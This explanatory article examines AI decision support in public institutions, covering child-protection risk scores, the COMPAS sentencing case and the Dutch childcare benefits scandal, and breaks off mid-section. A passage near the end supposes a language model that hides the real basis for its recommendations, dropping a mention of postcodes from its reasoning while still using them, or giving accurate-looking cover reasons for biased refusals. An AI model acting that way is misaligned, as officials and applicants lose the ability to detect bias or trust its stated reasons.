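# AI as ethical collaborator or opaque authority in public institutions: arguments and evidence

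## What it means for AI to support a public decision

Public institutions use artificial intelligence (AI) to score cases, draft documents and advise officials on decisions. Some hospitals run a model that flags patients who may be developing sepsis, and some courts show judges an estimate of how likely a defendant is to fail to appear for trial. A tool counts as decision support when it informs or advises a person who still makes the final decision. People disagree about how such tools affect that person's judgement. A tool may help a conscientious official notice more about a case, but it may also become an authority that the official follows and that neither the official nor the citizen can question.

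### Three roles in one decision

Child protection is an ordinary example. Agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year about suspected child abuse or neglect. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes how one county handles them. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers review the calls received since the last meeting. A team reads the allegation, looks up the family's history with the agency and any contact with the criminal courts, discusses the case, and decides whether to send an investigator to the home. The teams investigate about 30 per cent of the families, and the others often never learn that anyone reported them.

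The county's software can show the team a risk score, a number that ranks people or cases by the predicted chance of a specified outcome. Here the score runs from 1 to 20, and the outcome is that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years.

Software could play three different roles in that meeting. It could make the decision, for example if the county automatically opened an investigation for every family that scores 16 or more and closed every other file. Grimon and Mills could not include this kind of arrangement in their field trial because it was neither legal nor practicable. Software could also recommend a course of action, which the team would accept or reject. When a person must review or approve the output before it takes effect, the arrangement is usually called a human in the loop. Finally, software could supply information and objections. It might flag that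 two earlier reports described the same injury, or that the team's note gives no reason for leaving a toddler in the home, and the team would still have to work out what follows from that.

The county uses its score as information. Workers choose whether to open it, which they did in at least 73 per cent of decisions, and no rule ties their decision to the number. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gives its hotline workers a similar score under firmer instructions. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the Allegheny tool condenses hundreds of items of administrative data into one number, and county guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest-scoring cases, so a high score works as a recommendation. A tool's role therefore depends on the agency's rules for using it and cannot be determined from the software alone.

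Supplying information can also influence a decision. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries in the Canadian government's first public register of its AI systems. Many of the systems only retrieve, summarise or draft. Das and colleagues argue that even these reduce discretion, an official's lawful freedom to choose between outcomes in a particular case, because the official checks the system's interpretation of the file instead of interpreting it themselves. One Canadian tool highlights "essential details" for officers who assess applications to hire temporary foreign workers. The officer keeps the authority to decide, but may pay less attention to what the tool didn't highlight. This is an inference from written descriptions, since Das and colleagues did not watch officers at work.

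### Why public decisions differ from private ones

Somebody who dislikes one bank's credit model can apply to another bank, but a parent cannot choose a different child protection agency, and a defendant cannot choose a different court. The state can also use force to carry out its decisions. It can enter a home, remove a child or lock a person up. Both facts make a mistake more harmful to the person it affects.

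*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that administrative law in most democracies requires officials to give reasons for consequential decisions and to communicate them to the people affected. Private firms often have no such duty. Without reasons for these decisions, the people affected have little basis for contesting them. The same legal tradition also expects a specific public actor to answer for what the state does. An AI system threatens both duties when it is opaque, that is, when the people who use it or are subject to it cannot learn why it gave its output.

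### What a prediction leaves open

The morning meeting is for choosing what to do as well as for forecasting, so the best forecaster should not automatically prevail. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why by separating the steps of the process. Let X be what the agency knows about a family and Y the outcome it worries about. A scoring model estimates R(X) = E[Y | X], the expected outcome given X, which is a probability when the outcome is yes-or-no. Somebody then sets a threshold t and labels a family "high risk" when R(X) > t. Finally, an official chooses an action, D, which is the only step that can change what happens to the child.

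Data can improve the risk estimate R, but they cannot determine the threshold t above which an agency should investigate, because t depends on how bad the agency considers each kind of mistake. Suppose that an investigation would prevent the harm, that missing a child in danger counts as a loss of m, and that intruding on a family needlessly counts as a loss of w. For a family with risk p, investigating is better when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × w, which means when p is greater than w / (w + m). An agency that considers a missed child nine times as bad as a needless intrusion should therefore investigate when the risk is above 10 per cent. If it considers a missed child four times as bad, it should investigate only above 20 per cent. Two agencies that differed in this way would treat a family with a 15 per cent risk differently even if they used the same perfectly accurate model, and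 they could not settle which was right by collecting more data.

*AI Mismatches* (2025) observes that false alarms from the Allegheny tool can lead to families being separated unjustly, while a missed case can end in a child's death.

Child welfare agencies do change their threshold for accepting reports, which can change the share they accept even if parents behave no differently. *Child Maltreatment 2024* (Child Welfare Monitor, 2026), a blog analysis of the federal report of that name, calculates that the share of calls that US agencies accepted for a response fell from 57.6 per cent in 2017 to 47.1 per cent in 2024. The blog, which disapproves of the trend, attributes much of the fall to policy and practice. Some states give similar explanations, citing centralised intake or new screening tools. Nebraska accepted somewhat fewer reports after it dropped a rule requiring it to accept every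 report from a medical professional about a child aged five or under.

A second choice is what the model predicts. Agency records don't show maltreatment directly, so developers pick a stand-in. The developers of the tool that Grimon and Mills studied chose foster care placement because it is a fairly firm sign of serious concern. But placement is also a record of what the agency did in the past, and *AI Mismatches* points out that it tracks long-term risk, whereas workers have to judge whether the child is safe now. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research that describes such design decisions in Allegheny as policy choices outside democratic oversight.

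An agency must also decide whom to help. It can rank people by how badly they will fare without help, E[Y(0) | X], or by how much help would reduce the harm, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], where Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without help. Raji and colleagues give the example of homelessness services, where a widely used questionnaire ranks people by vulnerability, which expresses a concern for the worst-off. Giving scarce housing to those who would gain most from it could do more good on average, but might pass over some of the most vulnerable. Raji and colleagues want organisations to debate this choice openly, because otherwise they adopt, without being told, whichever choice is built into the tool they buy.

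A more accurate score does not necessarily lead to better results. Raji and colleagues cite systems that predict which pupils will drop out of school. Graduation rates rose at some sites, while others found little or no effect. A correct warning is of limited use if the school has no effective help to offer the pupil.

### Scoring models and language models

Most research on AI in government concerns scoring models. Developers train such a model on past cases to do one job, and it returns a number or a label. Some are fairly easy to inspect. The Allegheny tool that Rystrøm and colleagues use as an example is based on logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each factor a weight. An auditor can read the weights and see what raises a score. Other scoring models, such as deep neural networks, are hard even for experts to inspect.

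Developers train a language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, on the much more general task of predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Users then instruct it in ordinary sentences to do particular jobs, such as summarising a family's file, drafting a decision or arguing against one. An outside company has usually built the model, so the agency controls neither the training data nor the design. An agency that trusts the model's general competence can give the public false information. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which was supposed to explain local rules to business owners, wrongly told them that employers could take a share of their workers' tips.

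Risk scores and language models also fail officials in different ways. A social worker who receives a risk score of 17 can see that it comes without reasons. A language model can give a fluent explanation for any output, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the explanation may not reflect how the output was actually produced. They suggest that such persuasive text may make officials more deferential. This concern rests on reasoning, and evidence about risk scores cannot confirm or refute it. Of the 91 influential papers they reviewed, 41 per cent drew conclusions broader than the system under study could support.

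*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) finds that language models can help child welfare staff trace how a case has developed, but cannot reproduce the back-and-forth by which caseworkers reach decisions. The paper proposes using the models only as diagnostic aids. Staff sometimes use AI before anyone has decided what role it should have. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on or with AI in British public services, and several described council employees who secretly paste sensitive case notes into public chatbots.

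### Collaborator or authority

Four terms recur in the debate over how such tools affect officials. Automation bias means following a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting or ignoring the advice even when following it would improve decisions. An override is an official's decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, and it may be wise or foolish. Complementarity, which optimists hope for, means that a person with AI decides better than either does alone.

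There are good reasons to think that people and AI can complement each other in public decisions. A social worker with a few minutes per family cannot read hundreds of data fields, but a model can use them to produce a score. The worker has heard what the caller said that morning and can care about things the model was never built to predict, such as whether some groups are watched more closely than others. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that AI need not create an "ethics sink", their term for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears between people and an AI system. In their account, an agency can use AI legitimately if it keeps clear and just lines of human accountability, if the staff who use the system can verify that it works correctly, and if the system does not damage the agency's legitimacy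 or its care for the public interest. Used within those limits, AI might even make a bureaucracy more transparent.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that a judge or a doctor stands in a particular relation to the person whose life is at stake. Even when the machine is right, respect for that person requires someone to take up the decision, endorse it and feel its seriousness. An official who merely reports an output has not done so. A human could review the output and override it, but Susienka doubts that many would. They would face psychological and institutional pressure to go along with it, and frequent overrides would reduce the efficiency that justified buying the system.

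The two sides are closer than they look because both rely partly on claims about how officials work, which researchers can check. Susienka's argument from respect counts against software that makes decisions, however accurate it is. The argument counts against software that recommends or informs only if officials in practice stop judging for themselves. Schmitz and Bryson's framework fails wherever staff have neither the time nor the means to verify the system's output.

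Residents who have thought about councils using AI tend to support it, with conditions. *AI in Local Government* (2026) reports on a public dialogue that ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, commissioned in Cambridgeshire. Ninety-five residents discussed possible uses online, 29 of them met for a workshop in November 2025, and 26 participants returned in May 2026 to question the leaders of six live council projects. They liked AI for routine work but did not want it to make decisions with direct consequences for people's lives. They wanted a named person to be responsible for each application. "You can't hold AI responsible can you," one participant said. They also wanted an accessible way to challenge decisions and easy contact with a human being.

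Participants in the dialogue asked that, with a tool that predicts which council homes will need repairs, they be able to trace any decision back to what the AI, the data and the staff had each contributed. Tenants added that the council already knew about their cold, draughty homes and had done nothing, so better prediction might only lengthen the queue. Participants also worried that a tool for digitising planning maps would seem so accurate that the staff who check it would become less careful. Many assumed that all AI resembles ChatGPT, and some became more favourable to simpler, task-specific tools once the researchers had explained the difference. The group was small and came from one county, and the university that commissioned the dialogue also backs the projects, so the findings are more a considered list of conditions for using AI than a measure of public opinion.

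Those conditions and the scholarly dispute come down to much the same four questions, which anyone can put to a court, a welfare office or a child protection agency that uses AI:

1. Does the person depart from the tool, and in the right cases? A low override rate may be a sign of deference or of a good tool, so the count means little until someone compares the overrides with what happened afterwards.
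2. Can the official give reasons, and can the person affected contest them? "The score was high" does not tell a parent what to dispute.
3. Is someone answerable who has the power to change the result? An official who signs whatever appears on the screen can take the blame without having had any influence.
4. Are outcomes better, and for whom? An average may improve while one group pays for it. Agencies also see only the results of the choices they made: a court that detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have come back for trial.

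## The opacity objection and the Loomis case

Opacity became a constitutional question when a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after reading a risk score that a private company had calculated by a secret method. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using such scores, within limits and with written warnings. The case record shows unusually clearly what the defendant, the judge and the appeal court each knew about the tool.

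### The sentence and the score

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three charges, but the plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider them.

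The judge ordered a background report, which came with scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff place and supervise offenders and plan their treatment. The software uses a person's criminal file and interview answers to rate three risks from 1 to 10: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three.

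The report included a warning that risk scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the high scores were factors in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to six years in confinement followed by five under supervision, out of a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

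Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness testified that judges knew very little about how COMPAS reached its results and could not tell whether it had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge answered that the score had only corroborated other findings, and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it.

### The due process claim and the ruling

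Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, for three reasons. Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the information used to sentence him was accurate. The score described a group of similar offenders, but he had a right to an individualized sentence. COMPAS also took gender into account.

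Loomis based his secrecy argument on a 1977 decision in which the US Supreme Court sided with a man whose death sentence rested partly on information his lawyers had never seen. The Wisconsin justices thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions with his answers, including 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts made the score misleading, but he could not dispute the weight the formula gave each answer, which neither he nor the judge knew.

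The justices agreed that a sentence decided by group data would raise a due process problem. Wisconsin's own corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision would score medium or high for violence without having committed a violent offence. But the justices thought a judge could weigh such a score alongside other evidence. They accepted the use of gender because men and women reoffend at different rates, although the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used it because its workings were secret.

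No justice dissented. Under the ruling, a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. When Loomis took his case to the US Supreme Court, the Wisconsin Department of Justice made a similar distinction in its *Brief in Opposition* (2017), which described a trial court that considers a risk assessment without basing the sentence on it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

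The Wisconsin justices also required five warnings in any background report that contains a COMPAS score:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
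- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

### Could the warnings change a judge's reasoning?

Loomis's sentencing gives some reason to doubt that warnings prevent misuse. The judge already had a written warning against using the score to decide on imprisonment, and still cited the score when ruling out probation. The justices, however, concluded that the judge had given COMPAS little or no weight. They cited a law professor's view that officials who don't know the limits of these tools are likely to misuse them, but they cited no study showing that officials who have read a warning use them well.

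Most of the warnings tell a judge to be careful without saying how. The third, for example, does not say whether to read a black defendant's score of 8 as a 7 or a 5, or to ignore it. A table showing how many people in Wisconsin with each score had later reoffended would have been more useful, but the state had not done the study needed to make one. The computer scientist Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS takes no account of how serious the current crime is. The warnings leave out this fact, which a judge could use and many may not know.

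The duty to give independent reasons is more demanding, since an appeal court can examine them. But the reasons in this case were less independent of the score than they looked, because COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, according to Northpointe's guide. The judge cited Loomis's history and then cited a score calculated largely from that history, as if the score were separate confirmation. Because the weights were secret, nobody in court could say how much the score added to what the judge already knew.

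The claim that the sentence would have been the same is also hard to assess, because the judge spoke only about a report with no score, not one with a low score. If a low score would have made the judge reconsider, the score mattered and Loomis had good reason to want to examine it. Otherwise, the high score corroborated nothing, since evidence corroborates a finding only if contrary evidence would have weakened it.

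Justice Abrahamson joined the ruling but would have gone further by requiring judges to discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least have made them address the warnings. She also called her court's poor understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. At oral argument the justices repeatedly asked how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief. One case cannot show how judges in general treat risk scores, but researchers have since studied this in the field.

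The case also did not test whether the judge would depart from the tool, because the judge's assessment matched the tool's score. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10 per cent of cases. Responsibility was formally clear, since a named judge imposed the sentence and a higher court could reverse it. However, neither court could inspect or correct the formula. Nobody can know whether the score improved the outcome for Loomis, because the judge ruled out probation.

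There was some evidence about defendants as a group. The news organisation ProPublica had analysed about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated higher risk, while white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

### Three sources of opacity

Loomis's lawyers complained mainly about secrecy, but disclosure would not make every system understandable. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in a 2016 article, *How the Machine 'Thinks'*. A company or a state may keep the system secret. The people concerned may lack the expertise to read it. The model may also be so complex that even an expert with full access cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs.

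Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. If the owner keeps the formula secret, a court can order disclosure or an agency can refuse to buy the tool. If the defence lacks expertise, the state can provide it, for example by paying for a statistician. Complexity is harder to remedy, and may require using a simpler model or no model at all.

COMPAS was secret, and the justices' questions at oral argument show that they lacked expertise. It is less clear that the formula was too complex for an expert to understand. Rudin reports that COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and seems not to simply add them together, but outsiders could not learn much more while the formula was secret. Loomis is therefore good evidence that secrecy does harm, but weaker evidence that courts cannot use statistical models at all.

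### The argument from opacity

Critics of opaque tools want to reach a general conclusion, and their reasoning has three premises:

1. Public power owes reasons to the people it binds.
2. An opaque tool cannot supply the reasons for its output.
3. An official who adopts that output cannot supply them either.

It follows that even a correct decision based on an opaque tool's output lacks reasons that the state owes. Abiri (2026) draws this conclusion explicitly in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, arguing that people who cannot see a system's governing logic in terms they understand cannot come to regard its authority as rightful, however accurate the system is.

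### Does the state owe reasons?

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Lazar (2022) derives the duty of explanation from democracy. Those who govern must have good aims, follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise power, which in a democracy comes from the people's authorisation. The people cannot authorise or control what they cannot see, so a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether these conditions hold. Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables at random by computer, tells only the people selected and keeps no record. When a constable orders you to pick up litter, neither you nor any bystander can establish that the order has authority. Lazar argues that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

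Lazar holds that the state owes this explanation primarily to the whole political community. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) starts from the individual instead, and argues that people who live under institutions they cannot leave need to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them and contest mistakes. Vredenburgh calls these abilities informed self-advocacy. Teachers in Washington, D.C. lost these abilities after the city began to evaluate staff with a complex proprietary model in 2009. The city used the results in decisions about dismissal, and the teachers could find no one to explain why they had lost their jobs.

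Evidence that something went wrong is not always enough to challenge a decision. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, an applicant for low-skilled jobs who learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be unlawful discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and would not know what was objectionable about the test unless somebody told them why the employer thought it relevant. Vredenburgh therefore argues that institutions should state the rules they apply and the main reasons for them, and should provide free expert help in using this information.

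Some philosophers deny that people have a general right to an explanation. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) examine several versions of this right, including a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, and argue that in most cases it does not exist. According to a summary by the research group MINT Research, they think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. This is plausible for small decisions that are easy to reverse. If a council sends a parking permit to the wrong address, the resident needs a new permit more than an explanation of the software.

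Another objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that trials have shown to work over a less effective one whose mechanism doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine has three advantages that public institutions often lack. Researchers can test drugs in randomised trials, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result.

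None of these held in Loomis's case. Wisconsin had not validated COMPAS on its own population, and the state was asking for his punishment. A defendant in that position has little to protect him except reasons, so the first premise seems sound for sentencing, even if it does not hold for every decision an office makes.

### Readable models

Rudin argues that accurate tools do not have to be opaque. CORELS, a machine-learning method that searches data for short lists of if-then rules, produced a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes. Rudin reports that this model predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors. Justice Abrahamson cited a similar result from a 2014 study, in which gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did.

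COMPAS was not very accurate. A New York study found an accuracy of 71 per cent. In a 2010 study for California's prison system, its general reoffending scale scored 0.70 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This score just met the usual standard, and the violence scale fell short of it.

A short rule can be checked by hand, which protects defendants from data-entry errors. If clerks made independent mistakes in 1 per cent of the entries on a 130-item form, about 73 per cent of forms would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). Rudin notes that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes determined bail decisions. Loomis could check his 21 listed answers, but he could not tell which of them would have changed his score if they were wrong. With three rules about age and past crimes, he could have worked this out in a minute.

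Developers often build a second, simpler model that imitates an opaque one and present it as an explanation. Rudin objects that the imitation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time misdescribes it in one case out of ten, and even when the two agree, they may reach the same prediction in different ways. ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. Even if Rudin is right about how the formula works, the unequal error rates that ProPublica found remain.

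Developers can also tell people what would have changed the result. A residence permit system might tell an applicant that more savings would have led to approval. The political theorist Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, warns that such advice can increase the state's power over its recipients. Parents told that moving house or starting mental health treatment would lower their child's risk score would have little choice but to comply, without knowing why the change mattered or whether the system was sound.

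Rudin's argument shows that the second premise is false for some tools. If a readable model predicts equally well, opacity results from a purchasing decision, and the agency can avoid it. Rudin thinks agencies often fail to do so because a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but could hardly sell three rules that anyone can copy. The argument is strongest for tables of well-defined facts, such as age and arrests, and Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Readability also leaves the moral question open. A defendant who can see that a rule predicts reoffending from youth can ask why being young should count towards a longer sentence, but the rule does not justify it.

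### Are human judges any easier to understand?

Zerilli and colleagues asked in a 2019 article whether critics apply a double standard when they demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. Nobody can directly inspect a judge's reasoning either, and people often decide first and find their reasons afterwards. The Loomis case may contain an example. An appeal court had to accept a judge's statement about what the judge would have done without the score, and had no way to test it.

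Lazar replies that institutions don't need access to anyone's private thoughts. An official can state the procedure they followed, the evidence they used, the rationale they gave and who authorised them to decide. Others can then check whether similar cases received similar treatment. Wisconsin law works roughly this way. A judge must state the factors behind a sentence and how they affected it, and a higher court can overturn a sentence that rests on an irrelevant or improper factor. The stated reasons may not be the whole psychological truth, but they commit the judge to something others can dispute, whereas a score of 8 doesn't commit anyone to a particular reason.

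This reply also limits what critics can ask of algorithms. If a record of procedure, evidence and rationale is enough for a judge, demanding a complete account of every calculation from a machine would be inconsistent. Lazar accepts this and thinks AI systems could meet the same procedural standard. The double standard charge therefore applies to people who insist on total transparency, but it does not defend COMPAS, whose owner withheld even the rationale for the weights.

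Another reason to be strict about software is its scale. One judge's odd habits affect one courtroom, but Lazar points out that the head of Northpointe could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

### Justifying the rule instead of the output

The third premise is that officials who adopt an opaque output have no reasons to give. One reply is that an institution can defend its rule without explaining each result. A tax office, for example, defends the rule behind a penalty and shows that it applied the rule correctly, without justifying every penalty from first principles.

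Under Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, the government used an automated system to find people who had received too much in benefits. The system assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. If someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the system would treat them as having earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. They would appear to have had an income while out of work and would receive a demand for money they didn't owe. Vredenburgh notes that once the general method became public, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

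Pamuk thinks governments should concentrate on justifying whole systems, and that officials should say what a system is for, what its designers told it to optimise, how well it does so and who gains or loses. When the United Kingdom cancelled school exams during the pandemic, the government used an algorithm to assign A-level grades, which universities use for admission. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. Explaining one student's grade would not have revealed this pattern. The public could object once the government had explained how its aims of limiting grade inflation and keeping to past averages had shaped the results, and two senior officials left their posts.

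Pamuk also uses the case against Lazar. The algorithm was properly authorised, followed rules and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground, yet people reasonably thought it unfair. Pamuk concludes that citizens must be free to judge such systems by political standards as well as by existing procedural ones.

A justification for the whole system can show that a tool is suitable in general, but not that it is suitable for a particular defendant. Vredenburgh accepts fairly abstract explanations when an institution is handing out benefits. But when it imposes serious harms, as a court does when it sends someone to prison, the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that give people no opportunity to understand how to conform to the rules.

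The state could not have fully defended its use of COMPAS even at the level of the system. Northpointe had not built the tool for sentencing, and Wisconsin had no validation study of its own. The judge in La Crosse also could not verify that the tool worked correctly, as Schmitz and Bryson require. The opacity objection therefore succeeds against COMPAS as Wisconsin used it in 2016. It would not succeed against a readable, locally tested score that a judge used as one stated reason among several. Someone might still object to punishing people for what others like them have done.

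### When the tool writes its own reasons

A language model changes the opacity problem because it readily produces many reasons. An official who asks it to draft a refusal of benefits receives reasons to pass on to the applicant, but those reasons may have played no part in the model's recommendation.

Even the developer may not know why a model gave a particular response. Lazar observes that a response from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, might be due to its training data, later training with human feedback, or the filters around it. OpenAI kept the training data and the model's size secret, so an agency that used GPT-4 faced both trade secrecy and complexity.

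Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. That text is itself part of the model's output, so reading it cannot show whether it describes what produced the answer. If developers penalise a model for mentioning an applicant's postcode in its reasoning, the model might stop using the postcode, or it might only stop mentioning it, and an official could read the same text in both cases. Publishing a model's principles does not solve this problem either. Lazar welcomes the AI company Anthropic's decision to publish a "constitution", the written principles for its model Claude, but observes that how Claude applies them remains opaque.

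An official can sometimes act on a model's recommendation without knowing what produced it. If they read the file, confirm that the regulation applies and would refuse the claim on that ground alone, the reason has become their own. Similarly, a manager who checks a junior colleague's draft before signing it does not need to know the colleague's private motives.

Checking the draft is not enough when the official also relies on the model to choose between lawful outcomes or to select facts from a long file. Suppose a model recommends refusal more often for applicants with foreign names but always gives a missing document as the reason. If most files lack some document, each letter will be accurate, and an official who checks them one at a time will approve them all. The agency would find the bias only by comparing cases, for instance by submitting the same files with different names and counting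 how often the recommendation changed. Lazar recommends such comparisons but cautions that machine-learning systems are good at inferring race from other details. A model that inferred an applicant's origin from an address or a school could pass a test that changed only the name.

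## Dutch welfare algorithms: the childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's Smart Check

Nobody told the Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims why a model had selected those claims. They had less information than the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis in the same years, who saw a risk score and 21 of the answers behind it. The scandal over the benefit brought down a government. Amsterdam then tried to build a welfare model that avoided the known mistakes. The city made the model's scores explainable, tested it for bias and consulted welfare recipients about it, but abandoned it after one pilot.

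### How the benefits agency selected claims

Childcare benefit helps about 583,000 Dutch households pay for registered childcare. The benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, pays in advance, usually before anyone has checked the claim, and recovers any excess later. It was part of the tax authority at the time of the scandal. From 2011, politicians pushed the agency to concentrate on fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

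In 2013 the agency began to use a risk model for childcare and rent benefits. The Dutch data protection regulator described how it worked in a report of July 2020, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*:

1. Staff trained the model on past claims that they had labelled correct or incorrect.
2. The training produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre.
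3. Every month, before the payments went out, the agency ran new claims and changes to existing claims through the scorecard. Each received a score between 0 and 1.
4. The claims with the highest scores went to officials for a manual check. The system approved the rest automatically.

The agency said in one account that officials received the 100 highest-scoring claims, and in another that they checked every claim scoring above 0.8 and then worked down the list. The model selected about 26,000 childcare claims in 80 months, or roughly 325 a month, so 100 cannot have been the usual limit.

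One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. On the scorecard for May 2018, it was worth either 8 points or minus 1. The agency's director said that being a foreigner raised the score but could not produce a high score alone. Foreign parents need lawful residence to qualify for the benefit, but the scorecards had no indicator for it. A foreign parent with a valid permit therefore got the same points for nationality as one without a permit.

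The tax authority says it used this indicator from 2013. The regulator could confirm its use from March 2016 until October 2018, when the agency removed the indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors. Even the regulator had trouble finding this out. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator in writing that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks, and the agency's director did not correct that statement until April 2019.

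### What the official knew and what happened to the family

The model selected claims for review but did not decide entitlement. An official compared each selected claim with the legal requirements, sometimes after phoning the parent or asking for documents. This human in the loop could not see which indicators had raised the score, and so could not check whether the information behind them was correct or discount a score that nationality had pushed up.

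*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024) reports that officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the cases the model selected and left it unchanged or raised it in the rest, so they did not simply approve the model's selections. But the agency has no independent record of which claims were really wrong and cannot reconstruct whether the model was right to select a particular parent. Soon after the scandal, researchers used a survey experiment on Dutch civil servants to test whether officials follow such a score more readily when it fits a stereotype.

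Selection delayed the first payment on a new claim. If a parent changed an existing claim, the agency kept paying the old amount until the check was over. If documents were missing, the law required the agency to send a letter and then a reminder before it could stop the benefit. Officials often skipped the reminder. In a sample of 600 childcare claims that the model had selected, 221 parents did not reply fully to the first letter, and officials sent a reminder to only 71 of them. In some procedures the agency unlawfully stopped the benefit on the same day it sent the reminder.

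Parents then had to repay money they had already spent on childcare, sometimes thousands of euros. The agency also labelled 3,085 of the roughly 26,000 selected childcare claims, about 12 per cent, as "intent or gross negligence". It could refuse a personal repayment plan to a parent with this label. In some periods, any debt above a certain amount triggered the label, even if no one had looked for intent.

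Few people contested the result. Officials checked nearly 93,000 selected claims across both benefits, which led to 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals. In the childcare sample, 46 of the 67 parents who objected or asked for a revision succeeded. The agency had drawn equal numbers of cases for each outcome, so these figures do not give the success rate for all parents, but they suggest that many who never objected had valid grounds to do so.

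### How much of the harm came from the model?

A family's risk of harm depended on two things, its chance of being selected and its chance of harm once an official had the file:

P(harm) = P(selected) × P(harm | selected)

The model affected the chance of selection. What followed depended mostly on the law and on how officials applied it.

According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the odds that the model would select a childcare benefit recipient of foreign descent were 8.39 times the odds for other recipients in 2014, and 5.74 times in 2018. The odds are the probability of being selected divided by the probability of not being selected. If the model selected 1 per cent of other recipients, the 2014 ratio would mean that it selected about 8 per cent of those of foreign descent.

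Deleting nationality from the scorecard would have left much of the inequality in place. The agency also checked parents because they received large amounts, and the ratio for this much simpler criterion was still 5.60 in 2014. A government analysis in 2022 found that another of the model's indicators, based on age and the citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect.

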